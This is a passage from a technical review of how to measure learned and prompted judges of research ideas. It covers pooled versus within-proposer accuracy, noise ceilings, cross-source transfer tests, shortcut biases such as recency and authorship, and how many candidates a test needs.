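Six ideas make 15 pairs. Nine pairs contain one idea from each proposer, and the judge gets all nine right because it scores everything from B above everything from A. The other six pairs contain two ideas from the same proposer, and the judge gets all six wrong. The pooled results are:

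- pair accuracy = 9/15 = 60%
- tau = (9 − 6)/15 = 0.20
- rho = 1 − 6 × (4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 0 + 4)/(6 × 35) = 1 − 96/210 = 0.54

The pooled r is even higher, at 0.84, which gives an R² of 0.70. Yet within each proposer, pair accuracy is 0% and tau, rho and r are all −1. R² within each proposer is 1, which is misleading because squaring r removes the sign and hides the fact that the ranking is reversed. A team using this judge to choose among B's proposals would run B1, the worst of the three.

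Pooled accuracy can also be low even when the judge ranks each proposer's ideas well. If the judge ordered each proposer's ideas perfectly but scored all of A's above all of B's, its pooled accuracy would be 40%. Researchers should therefore report both pooled and within-source figures. The pooled figure is relevant to choosing from a mixed pool, and the within-source figure to choosing among one proposer's ideas on one task, which is what a judge usually does in an automated research loop.

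Researchers who evaluate machine translation have long made this distinction. Deutsch and colleagues describe calculating a correlation over all translations at once, within each source sentence, or within each translation system. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) still uses these three groupings. For research ideas, the task corresponds to the sentence and the proposer to the system. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) explicitly links this work to reward models and recommends that their developers also report performance on individual outputs.

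Translation researchers also check for shortcuts. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) includes "sentinel" metrics that receive only part of the input. One receives the source sentence but no translation, so it gives every translation of that sentence the same score. A good measure of metric quality should rank it near the bottom. An equivalent judge of research ideas would receive only the proposer's name. In the example above, it would get the nine mixed pairs right and tie on the other six, for a pooled accuracy of 80%. That is higher than the accuracy of the judge given the ideas themselves, although the name-only judge could not rank two ideas from the same proposer.

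R² can vary as much between tasks as between proposers. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, Opus 5.5 had a pooled R² of 0.49 across eight tasks, but its R² was 0.94 on classifying toxic comments and 0.39 on identifying dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.81 to 0.02.

### From accuracy to the value of a choice

An accuracy figure does not directly tell a team how much better its selected ideas will be. A simple model can provide an estimate. Suppose that true quality and the judge's scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. For two ideas drawn at random, the difference in quality and the difference in score are also jointly normal with correlation r. The judge is right when both differences have the same sign, and the probability of that is

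pair accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This agrees with the formulas in *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (2009), which gives tau as (2/π) × arcsin(r) and rho as (6/π) × arcsin(r/2). Solving for r in terms of accuracy gives r = sin(π × (accuracy − 1/2)).

If a judge's scores have correlation r with quality, an idea scored s standard deviations above average has an expected quality r × s standard deviations above average. The highest of ten independent normal scores averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the judge's top choice among ten ideas has an expected quality about 1.54r standard deviations above average. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) derives the same rule for any number of candidates. The judge achieves a fraction r of the gain from perfect selection.

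| Pair accuracy | r | R² | tau | rho | Gain from best of 10, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 63.6% | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| 77% | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 1.15 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.46 |

Wen and colleagues report 77% accuracy on published ideas and 63.6% on a small set of unpublished ones. If the candidates on a task have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, these figures suggest gains of 2.3 and 1.3 points over a random choice, so the 13-point drop in accuracy would remove almost half of the gain.

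Generating more candidates is a poor substitute for a better judge. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the expected maximum of n normal draws grows only about as fast as √(2 log n). For 100 candidates, the expected maximum is 2.51, so a judge with an r of 0.41 would gain 1.04 standard deviations. A judge with an r of 0.75 gains more than that from ten candidates, and the weaker judge would need more than 200 to match it.

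These estimates depend on several assumptions:

- Quality and scores are jointly normal, so the judge must be as reliable among the best ideas as among the worst. The evaluators tested by Xin and colleagues mostly were not.
- The test pairs and the ten candidates are independent random draws from the same pool. Ten variations on one idea would offer less to choose from.
- The accuracy is ordinary pair accuracy against correct labels. The two figures from Wen and colleagues are order-consistent, so the corresponding pair accuracies could be as high as 88.5% and 81.8%. On this count the table may underrate their system.
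- There are no ties. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* describes a judge of general model outputs with an r of 0.27, which should have captured 27% of the possible gain. It captured 21%, with a tie rate of 67%.

The two-proposer example violates the normality assumption. Its pooled accuracy of 60% converts to an r of 0.31, but the actual r is 0.84 when the proposers are pooled and −1 within each proposer. The conversion is best applied to one source at a time.

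### Easy pairs and narrow pools

The same judge scores higher when the ideas in each pair are further apart. Under the normal model, a judge with an r of 0.5 orders 67% of random pairs correctly. For pairs exactly one, two and three standard deviations apart, it would get 66%, 79% and 89% right. Mule and colleagues built their test from pairs close to these three distances, and this judge would get 73% right on their mixture. The conversion formula would turn that 73% into an r of 0.65 instead of 0.5.

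Their test omits near-ties, which would make up about 43% of random pairs from a normal pool. The minimum gaps in the test by Xin and colleagues have a similar effect. It is sensible to filter out doubtful labels this way, but the resulting accuracy does not apply to an ordinary pool of candidates.

Near-ties are hard to rank partly because their labels may be due to chance. Bansal and colleagues note that the sign of a change smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation may depend on how the data were split into training and test sets. Excluding such changes made every model more accurate at predicting whether an idea would help.

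The spread of quality in the pool has a similar effect. Suppose a judge has an r of 0.75, and the candidates' standard deviation halves while the judge's errors stay the same size, perhaps because one proposer writes fairly similar ideas. The same judge's r falls to 0.49 and its pair accuracy from 77% to 66%. The gain from the best of ten falls by two-thirds, from 1.15 to 0.38 of the original standard deviations, because the candidates differ less and the correlation is weaker.

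A judge also scores higher when the ideas in the pool vary widely in quality. Bansal and colleagues include ideas meant to make results worse, which probably raises the R² values they report. So a drop in accuracy on a new source may reflect a narrower range of quality rather than weaker judgment. Researchers can check this by reporting the spread of true scores in each source.

### Noisy labels and the noise ceiling

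Even a perfect judge cannot score 100% if some labels are wrong. For correlations, the highest expected score is called the noise ceiling. It is the square root of the labels' reliability, which is the share of their variation that reflects real differences in quality. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a study from another field, compared a model's predictions with average human ratings of images. The noise ceiling was 0.737, so the model's correlation of 0.26 was about 35% of that ceiling.

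Noise in experimental results also limits how accurate a judge can appear. Suppose that chance variation between runs has half the standard deviation of true quality. The reliability of a single run is then 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and a perfect judge's scores would correlate with the results at r = √0.8 ≈ 0.89. In the normal model, that judge would appear to rank 85% of pairs correctly. Averaging four runs of each idea would raise this to 92%.

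For labels that are simply reversed, such as a misread results table, the calculation is easier. If a share e of labels is wrong and the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the labelling errors, then

measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

where a is the judge's accuracy against correct labels. At the 11% error rate that Wen and colleagues found before checking, a judge that was really 80% accurate would score 73%. At the final rate of 2.5%, it would score 78.5%.

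Errors in the labels can also inflate a judge's score if the judge has learned them. Uneven tuning, for example, sometimes lets a paper's new method win when it shouldn't. A judge that has learned to favour whichever idea looks like the new method will agree with those labels, and its mistakes will count as correct answers.

### Human agreement as a ceiling

When the labels are opinions, researchers can estimate the noise by asking more people. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did this for AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Nobody ran the proposed experiments, so the labels measure expert preference rather than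 experimental results.

The researchers' first judgments agreed 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After discussion, agreement was 49% overall and 68% among judgments that a researcher held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues kept only these high-confidence judgments, required a gap of at least two points between the two proposals, and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimated that other researchers would agree with 77% of the labels on the remaining 92 pairs.

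That estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs the limit on repeated proposals removes. It also combines scores from different people for most pairs, because the two proposals often had different reviewers. Where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but this covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

A judge could in principle score higher than 77%, which is how well another researcher would do. Agreement between two people reflects the errors of both, while a perfect judge would lose points only through errors in the label. Suppose that each opinion independently matches the order most researchers would favour with probability q. Two opinions then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so 77% agreement gives a q of 0.87, and a judge that always found the favoured order would score about 87%. The normal model gives a slightly lower figure of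 83%. With the original agreement of 53%, the same judge would score only about 60%, so without the filtering the benchmark could hardly have distinguished an excellent judge from one that guessed at random.

Agreement rates also need to be compared with chance. In the study by Wen and colleagues, experts agreed with the majority vote of their group 75.1% of the time. Because each expert's own vote counted towards that majority, five people flipping coins would agree with theirs 69% of the time.

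Baig and colleagues tested 19 prompted judges on the 92 pairs. They averaged each model's stated probabilities over both orders of presentation, so chance is 50%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest at 60%, and the lowest score was 41%. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and every model except Fable 5 was within the range expected from guessing. Even Fable 5's lead is weak evidence, since the best of 19 independent guessers should score about 60% on 92 pairs. Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when allowed more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time, which is somewhat more convincing.

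Pooling also hides a large difference in these results. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. The explanations the models gave suggest this is because they often favoured the proposal that answered the question more directly, even though they had seen the researchers' instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

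## Designing a test that crosses sources

Developers usually test a model on a random part of its data that they held out from training. For a judge of research ideas, this test is easier than the real job, because the test ideas have the same authors, style and tasks as the training ideas, and the same rule decides which idea is better. A pattern that holds throughout the source will raise the test score even if it has nothing to do with quality.

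Mule and colleagues' leaderboard data show how this can happen. Their training and test sets share benchmarks, and a single code-generation leaderboard accounts for 864 of the 11,488 pairs. Newer ideas also tend to win in both sets. In the test set, the newer idea wins 55% of pairs and the older one wins 21%, while in the rest both ideas are from the same year. Always picking the newer idea, and guessing at random when both are from the same year, would get about 67% of test pairs right.

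Wen and colleagues split their data by date, which is stricter. But the papers after the cutoff come from the same conferences as those before it, the same language model wrote the summaries for both groups, and the same vote over benchmarks decided every label.

### Three kinds of change

A new source can differ from the training data in its candidates, its task, or the definition of "better" used to label it. A judge may rank well under one of these changes and poorly under another, so a good test measures the effect of each one separately.

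The ideas being judged change when a different person or language model writes them. The system by Wen and colleagues kept much of its accuracy on 33 pairs that each matched an unpublished idea with its baseline, getting 63.6% right even though a language model had written about half of the unpublished ideas. In contrast, PairRM, a general reward model for chatbot answers, agreed with two experts on 78% of 50 pairs in which language models had written both ideas, but on only 12% of 50 pairs that compared a human's idea with a language model's, in a test by Xin and colleagues.

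The task changes when the ideas concern another dataset, field or training set-up. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model to judge responses to Python programming instructions. It then judged answers to US history questions with 84% accuracy. However, the best judge by Mule and colleagues fell from 77.1% to 45.7% on leaderboards outside language processing.

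The meaning of "better" changes when the labels come from a different kind of evidence, even if the ideas stay the same. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on GPT-4's preferences between chatbot answers. It predicted people's preferences on Chatbot Arena with 74.4% accuracy, matching a model trained on those preferences. But when Xin and colleagues tested the citation-trained judge by Tong and colleagues, it ordered 60.6% of citation pairs correctly and only 51.6% of review pairs, where chance is 50%.

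Many tests change several things at once. The test set from outside language processing also had later papers, descriptions written by a different language model, and no minimum performance gap between the two ideas being compared. The new field may therefore explain only part of why the judge did worse.

### Prompt shift and response shift

Studies of general reward models, which score a chatbot's response to a prompt, had already separated two of these changes. A shift in prompts corresponds roughly to a new task, and a shift in responses to new candidates.

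*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested a model that judges English summaries after translating parts of its test set into French, Spanish and German. The model's accuracy was 72.3% on the original English, 70.3% with translated prompts, 65.7% with translated responses, and 64.4% with both translated. Translating the responses lowered accuracy more than translating the prompts did, and it also widened the average gap between the model's confidence and its actual accuracy from 14.5 to 20.0 percentage points. But translation is a crude stand-in for a new proposer, so the sizes of these drops may not apply to research ideas.

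Lin, Seto and colleagues used more realistic shifts and changed only one thing in each. For prompt shift, they trained on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, with the same people labelling both. For response shift, they kept the prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset but had a different language model write the responses, which GPT-4 labelled under the original rules.

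One study compared ordinary reward models with those implicit in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate scorer. The two kinds were about equally accurate on data like their training data, but on data from other sources the implicit models were 3 percentage points less accurate on average, and up to 7 points less in the worst case. A random held-out split would have resembled the training data, so it could not have shown which kind to prefer.

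Later work has found the same weakness in newer models. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a 2025 survey, also considers shifts between whole domains and concludes that existing reward models generalise poorly, especially those that output a score directly. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) suggests that written reasoning may help. It compares two kinds of model that estimate how likely an attempt at a problem is to succeed, one that reasons in writing and one that only outputs a score. The reasoning model's error was slightly smaller on familiar mathematics problems and less than half as large on harder competition problems. Judges of research ideas show some sign of this too. Mule and colleagues found that a judge trained on labels alone did best on their own test set, but their best reasoning judge beat it by 3 points on leaderboards outside language processing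 and by 4 points on the test pairs from Wen and colleagues. The reasoning judge's written explanations were often superficial, though, so the reasoning may not be the cause.

### Reading a train-by-test table

The results of a transfer test fit in a table with training sources as rows and test sources as columns. Lin, Seto and colleagues report enough results to fill one. The figures below are pair accuracies for ordinary reward models built on a 2-billion-parameter language model. HH-RLHF is another set of human preferences between chatbot answers.

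| Trained on | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7% | 58.0% | 74.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 63.9% | 70.4% | 67.4% |
| Arena | 66.2% | 54.2% | 74.1% |

Figures in the same row are hard to compare because each column contains different pairs. The UltraFeedback model scores 77.7% on its own source and 74.4% on Arena, but even the model trained on Arena scores only 74.1% there. The drop is probably due to harder pairs or noisier labels in Arena, and the UltraFeedback model seems to have lost nothing in transfer.

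On HH-RLHF, the UltraFeedback model falls by almost 20 points to 58.0%, while the model trained on HH-RLHF gets 70.4%. About 7 points of the fall are therefore due to the test set and 12 to weak transfer.

Clymer and colleagues express this comparison as a ratio. They divide the accuracy of the transferred model by that of a model tuned on the target source. For UltraFeedback to HH-RLHF, the ratio is 58.0/70.4, or 82%. This sounds better than it is, because random guessing would get 50/70.4, or 71%. Subtracting chance from both figures gives a clearer measure:

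share of skill kept = (transferred accuracy − 50) / (target-trained accuracy − 50)

The result is 39% for HH-RLHF and 101% for Arena. With a rank correlation, where chance is zero, one can divide directly.

The target-trained model's score is an imperfect benchmark. It can be too low if there is little target data. The Arena data contain 22,000 comparisons and UltraFeedback 340,000, so a model trained on more Arena data might have scored well above 74.1%. The score can also be too high if the model learns shortcuts in the target data. To limit this, Clymer and colleagues tuned on no more than 650 target examples and removed misleading cues from some of the datasets.

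### Building the table for research ideas

The same layout works for learned judges, but experimental results need more controls than chatbot preferences do:

1. Choose sources that differ in one respect. To test new proposers, for example, give each of them the same tasks and background material. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ideation Arena*, gave 14 language models and 5 research agents the same paper titles and abstracts for each task. Researchers then compared the proposals without knowing which system had written them.
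2. Use one executor for every candidate, with the same computing budget and number of repeat runs. Otherwise a proposer may look worse only because the executor has trouble with its style.
3. Hold out one proposer or dataset at a time. Train the judge on the other sources, using the same number of candidates in each row of the table. If the held-out source is large enough, train another judge on part of it as a yardstick.
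4. Form pairs within each source, because pairs that mix proposers can hide a reversed ranking. Match the pairs across sources by the size of the gap in measured performance.
5. Score an untrained copy of the judge's base model, a strong prompted judge, and simple rules such as "pick the longer idea" on exactly the same pairs.

Holding out a source means removing it from training. Chen and colleagues instead removed one research area at a time and recalculated their ranking of systems. The new rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.998 with the original, which shows that no single area dominates the ranking. This is not a test of transfer, because each new ranking shares most of its data with the original.

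The test must match the gaps across sources because a different mix of easy and hard pairs can look like a change in skill. On a source with only hard pairs, the accuracy of the best judge by Mule and colleagues would fall from 77.1% to 70.9% even if it judged every kind of pair as well as before. The gaps should be measured in the same units for every source, or in multiples of the noise between repeat runs. If each source uses its own standard deviation, a gap of one standard deviation will be smaller, and harder to judge, in a source whose ideas are all similar.

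When the new source is too small to train its own judge, an untrained baseline can help separate weak transfer from harder pairs. On the leaderboards outside language processing, the learned judge fell by 31 points, while a prompted GPT-5 fell by 15, from 61.1% to 46.0%. GPT-5 had no training on either set, so the new pairs were probably harder. The learned judge also lost its 16-point lead over GPT-5, which suggests that about half of its fall was due to weak transfer. This split is rough because both judges' scores count a pair as correct only if the judge got it right in both orders of presentation.

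A baseline can also show that good transfer has a simple cause. Clymer and colleagues found that reward models tend to give higher scores to responses with low perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns high probability, which partly explains results such as the 84% on history questions. They therefore use a zero-shot baseline that picks the response with lower perplexity, and credit training only with the improvement over it.

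If the judge selects candidates from large pools, the test also needs a random sample from each pool. *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) compares ways of generating data transformations for image classifiers and scores each candidate with a short training run. On one dataset, brute-force search produced the highest average selection scores but the lowest average results after longer training. The study did not include a random sample of the brute-force candidates, so it cannot separate the quality of the pool from the effect of the selection rule.

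### Shortcut tests

A shortcut test compares a judge's accuracy on two groups of pairs: those where a suspected feature points to the better idea, and those where it points to the worse one. A judge that relies on the feature will do much better on the first group.

Wen and colleagues tested their system on three features that might mislead a human expert. It was about as accurate when the newer idea was better as when the older one was. It slightly favored longer ideas. Adding the names of ten famous laboratories, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to the description of the losing idea had little effect on its judgments.

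They then used a language model to look for shortcuts they had not thought of. In each of 500 rounds, it received five pairs, sorted into ideas the system had preferred and ideas it had rejected, and described how the two groups differed. The researchers then checked each proposed difference against the whole test set and kept 289 that favoured the winning idea in 25% to 75% of pairs.

On average, the system was right on 81.3% of pairs where the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% of the rest. For 34 of the 289 hypotheses, accuracy on the rest was below 62%. One of these 34 concerned a focus on a specific domain with detailed, tailored mechanisms. The system was right on 80.6% of pairs where that feature pointed to the winner and 62.0% of the rest.

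These gaps do not prove that the system uses shortcuts. If specialised methods really do win more often, a good judge should favour them, and so will make more mistakes when they lose. Many of the hypotheses also overlap, so they are not 289 separate tests. Still, Wen and colleagues say they cannot rule out reliance on spurious features.

Mule and colleagues report similar tests for their best judge, again counting only pairs that it got right in both orders:

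| Test pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 77.1% |
| Longer idea wins | 78.5% |
| Shorter idea wins | 75.8% |
| Newer idea wins | 84.9% |
| Older idea wins | 69.7% |
| Both ideas from the same year | 65.4% |
| All pairs, with the winning idea reworded | 80.4% |

Length had little effect on this judge, although two versions trained to reason did about 12 points better when the longer idea won. Recency had a much larger effect. The descriptions contained no dates, so the judge probably inferred an idea's age from its methods. Newer methods are often better, as Mule and colleagues point out, but this doesn't help rank a batch of proposals that one language model wrote on the same day. The same-year figure of 65.4% is more relevant to such a batch than the headline 77.1%. Difficulty doesn't explain the gap, because among hard pairs alone the judge got 79.6% right when the newer idea won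 and 62.8% when both ideas came from the same year.

The paraphrase test is weak evidence that the judge ignores wording. Gemini 2.5 Pro reworded only the winning idea in each pair, and accuracy rose by three points. If wording had no effect, accuracy would have stayed at about 77%, so the rise may mean that the judge gives higher scores to Gemini's style. Rewording the losing ideas as well would help to test this.

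Style influences the scores that general reward models give. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured how typical each response was of one language model compared with a panel of others, and correlated this with the scores from five reward models. The average strength of the correlation was only about 0.1, but for some language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4. They also found that attempts to fix a bias can reverse it. An older reward model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised long correct answers so heavily that they sometimes preferred a shorter wrong one. A length test should therefore check for bias towards short answers as well as long ones.

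IdeaReward, the judge by Xin and colleagues, may rely on whether a human or a machine wrote an idea. Its two versions agreed with experts on 98% and 100% of the pairs that set a human idea against a machine-written one, but on only about 67% of review pairs. It was also trained on human-against-machine pairs, from which it could have learned this shortcut. Xin and colleagues report that simple heuristics do not explain its overall performance. A more direct check would be to collect pairs in which the machine-written idea is better and see whether the judge still ranks the human one higher.

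A judge that passes every shortcut test on its own source may still fail on another. If one language model wrote all the descriptions, they may be too similar in style for a style test to detect anything. A feature that nobody thought to test may also mislead the judge on a new source.

A signal can also be valid on one dataset but not on another. The short training runs in *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* measure actual performance, so quirks of wording can't affect them. Their correlation with longer training results was 0.76 on a dataset of house-number photographs but about zero on a different image dataset. A learned judge could likewise learn something that is true of one benchmark but not of the next.

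### How many candidates a test needs

Small tests say little about rank correlation. Fisher's transformation, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty, converts a correlation r into

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

On this scale, the standard error is about 1/√(n − 3) for n candidates. A rho of 0.40 becomes 0.424. With 30 executed candidates, the standard error is 0.192, so the 95% interval is 0.424 ± 1.96 × 0.192, or about 0.05 to 0.80. Converted back to rho, the interval is about 0.05 to 0.66, so the judge could be nearly useless or very good. The formula was designed for Pearson correlations, and the true interval for rho is slightly wider.

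The table shows how the interval narrows with more candidates. Its last column is based on 65 GPU-hours per experiment, the average in the records Wang and colleagues collected.

| Candidates | 95% interval for a rho of 0.40 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.05 to 0.66 | 1,950 |
| 100 | 0.22 to 0.55 | 6,500 |
| 220 | 0.28 to 0.51 | 14,300 |

Showing that a judge does worse on a new source than on its original source takes even more candidates. Researchers would need about 220 from each source to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the true rho from 0.60 to 0.40 at the 5% significance level. With 30 from each and a measured rho of 0.60 on the original source, the drop would be significant only if the measured rho on the new source were below about 0.16. Tests on small, quick tasks are therefore much more practical, although their results may not apply to larger, slower ones.

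Counting pairs overstates the size of a test. Thirty candidates form 435 pairs, and a rho of 0.40 corresponds to a pair accuracy of about 64% if scores and quality follow a joint normal distribution. Treating the 435 pairs as independent gives a 95% interval of 59% to 68%. But the pairs share candidates, so this interval is too narrow. Converting the interval for rho instead gives roughly 52% to 74%, more than twice as wide.

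The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, can account for this if researchers resample candidates. They draw 30 candidates at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and calculate accuracy on the pairs among them, leaving out any pair that matches a candidate with itself. They repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. To compare two judges, they should use the same draws for both and look at the difference in accuracy.

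Mule and colleagues resampled pairs, keeping the two orders of each pair together, which avoids counting a pair twice. But their 869 test pairs come from fewer than 700 ideas, so many ideas must appear in more than one pair, and the tests probably overstate how certain the results are.

The number of sources matters as well as the number of candidates. A test with 500 candidates from one new language model gives a precise result for that model but little evidence about others. Researchers with many held-out proposers can estimate uncertainty by resampling the proposers first and then the candidates within each, but reporting each proposer's result separately is more informative when there are only three or four.

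## Ideas written by other proposers

The most direct test would be to train a judge on one language model's executed ideas and have it rank another model's, with the same tasks and executor. A literature search found no such experiment, so there are no rank correlations or pair accuracies to report for each pairing of training and test proposers.

A lack of data does not seem to be the obstacle. Zheng and colleagues have labelled programs from two automated agents, but they only tried prompting language models, which picked the better program in 61.5% of pairs when the prompt included a written analysis of the data. Wang and colleagues call training a dedicated predictor on experimental records a natural next step. Foster and colleagues mention an earlier paper that proposed training a judge for research agents but did not build one.

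Foster and colleagues come closest to the missing design, although their judges were prompted rather than trained. They took 1,000 pairs of programs from old runs of their research agent, in which three language models (gpt-oss-120b, GPT-4o and CWM) had written the candidates. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each chose the more promising program in 65% to 67% of pairs. Another model, which read all three explanations before deciding, reached 69%. The team used these pairs to choose the judge's settings, such as how many earlier results to show it, then applied those settings to candidates from a fourth model, Qwen3.6-27B. The judge still chose better-than-average candidates. But the team pooled the first three proposers in its accuracy figures and reported no pair accuracy for the fourth.

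Learned reward models for related tasks keep some skill on new proposers. *CodeScaler* (2026) tests a reward model for code on programs written by two models outside the Qwen family. Keeping the highest-scored of eight programs raised the share of contest problems solved from 18.4% to 25.1% for DeepSeek-Coder and from 15.9% to 21.8% for Llama 3.1. Two other reward models gave smaller gains. These figures do not show how much accuracy the reward model lost on the new proposers, because the possible gain depends on how often at least one of the eight programs was correct.

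*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) uses the actions an agent has taken so far to predict whether it will complete a task. The paper reports that the predictor also works for agents built on language models that were not in its training data. This task is easier than judging research ideas because a half-finished attempt already contains part of the result. Judging a program from its text is also easier, because the text fully determines what will run.

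### The test on unpublished ideas

Among judges trained on labels from executed experiments, only the system by Wen and colleagues has been tested on ideas from a new kind of proposer. It was trained on methods from published papers and tested on 35 unpublished ideas for prompting language models, about half of them from a language-model agent and the rest from researchers. Experts had implemented every idea, apparently as part of the project that Si and colleagues later reported in full. None of this work was online, so the judge could not have memorised the results.

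Wen and colleagues paired each idea with its baseline, the existing method it was meant to improve on. After they dropped ties, 33 pairs remained, and the system got 21 right (63.6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 78%). The true accuracy could therefore be no better than chance, or as high as the 77.0% the system reached on published ideas.

The result is also limited because the system judged whether a new idea would beat an existing method, whereas a judge in a research loop has to pick the best of several new ideas. Wen and colleagues do not report how many of the 33 ideas beat their baselines. Always picking the new idea would have scored the same 63.6% if 21 of them did, and always picking the baseline would have scored the same if only 12 did.

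The paper reports no separate score for the machine-written ideas, so its claim that the system generalises to them has little support. They account for about 17 pairs, and an accuracy near 64% on that few pairs would have an interval of about 41% to 83%. In addition, the system read summaries of the papers that the experts wrote after running the experiments, rather than the agent's own proposals. Those summaries had probably lost most of the agent's style, so the test covered new content more than a new way of writing.

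The fall from 77.0% to 63.6% may have nothing to do with the proposers. With so few pairs, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in nine. The subject matter also differs, since all the unpublished ideas concern language processing. On the 45 published language-processing pairs that human experts also judged, the system scored 64.4%. Wen and colleagues describe those pairs as a challenging subset, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the unpublished ideas were about as hard for the system as difficult published ones in the same field.

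A convincing version of this test would need to be several times larger. If the true accuracy is 63.6%, researchers would need just over 100 pairs for an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 50%. Experts spent an average of 103 hours on each idea, so a test of that size would take more than 10,000 hours of work.

### Human ideas against machine-written ideas

Xin and colleagues tested many more judges on machine-written ideas, but their labels were based on opinion. They took 50 human ideas from submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and paired each with an idea from a language model. The model received only a topic for half of these pairs, and for the other half it received the human idea's research question and motivation and had to supply the method and experiments. Another 50 pairs contain two machine-written ideas. Two researchers independently chose the better idea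 in each pair, and their choices agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The table shows how often each judge agreed with the researchers. Chance is 50% in both columns.

| Judge | Type | Human against AI | AI against AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| pair-preference-model | General reward model | 8% | 70% |
| PairRM | General reward model | 12% | 78% |
| ArmoRM | General reward model | 16% | 44% |
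| Skywork-Reward-V2 | General reward model | 21% | 71% |
| QRM | General reward model | 24% | 70% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | General reward model | 24% | 62% |
| RRM-7B | General reward model | 34% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-GRM-16B | General reward model | 41% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompted | 45% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | Prompted | 67% | 76% |
| GLM-5.2 | Prompted | 68% | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | Prompted | 79% | 82% |
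| Qwen3.8-27B | Prompted | 81% | 91% |
| SciJudge (Tong and colleagues) | Trained on citations | 20% | 52% |
| CycleReviewer | Trained to review papers | 52% | 60% |
| DeepReviewer | Trained to review papers | 52% | 79% |
| IdeaReward, Llama version | Trained on research ideas | 100% | 91% |
| IdeaReward, Qwen version | Trained on research ideas | 98% | 94% |

The general reward models average 22.5% on the mixed pairs and 63% on pairs of machine-written ideas. They can often tell a better machine-written idea from a worse one, but they rank most machine-written ideas above the human ideas that the researchers preferred. Xin and colleagues call this a strong bias towards text from language models.

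GLM-5.2 had rewritten every human idea to remove names and results, so a simple preference for machine prose can't explain the bias. Method names are one possible cause, judging by the examples that Xin and colleagues print. The rewriting rules remove any name that a paper gave its method and forbid new abbreviations, while one of the machine-written ideas introduces a "Structured Reasoning Reward Model (SRRM)". A judge could often tell from such names alone whether an idea came from a human or a machine, and a reward model trained on chatbot answers may give a method credit for sounding finished.

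Training on human research does not remove the bias either. SciJudge was trained on citations to published papers, yet it agreed with the researchers on only 20% of the mixed pairs. If a team used such a judge to select from a pool of human-written and machine-written ideas, the judge would pick mostly machine-written ones, whatever their quality.

### Judgement or recognition of the author

IdeaReward scored 98% and 100%, but it may have avoided this problem by learning from its training data to favour human authors. The human idea won by default in 826 of the mixed training pairs, and GPT-5.6-Sol chose the winner in the other 865, so authorship alone decided the label in about half of them. The researchers also seem to have preferred the human idea in most of the test pairs, since judges that favour machine-written ideas scored so low. A judge that simply picked the human-written idea each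 time would probably have scored very well.

Recognizing human writing doesn't help when both ideas in a pair are machine-written, yet IdeaReward still scored 91% and 94% on such pairs. Its Llama version is fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 53% on the same pairs when prompted, so training clearly taught it something besides a preference for human authors. But IdeaReward has no clear lead over the best prompted judge, Qwen3.8-27B, which reached 91% with no training on the task. With 50 pairs, the difference between 91% and 94% is one or two pairs.

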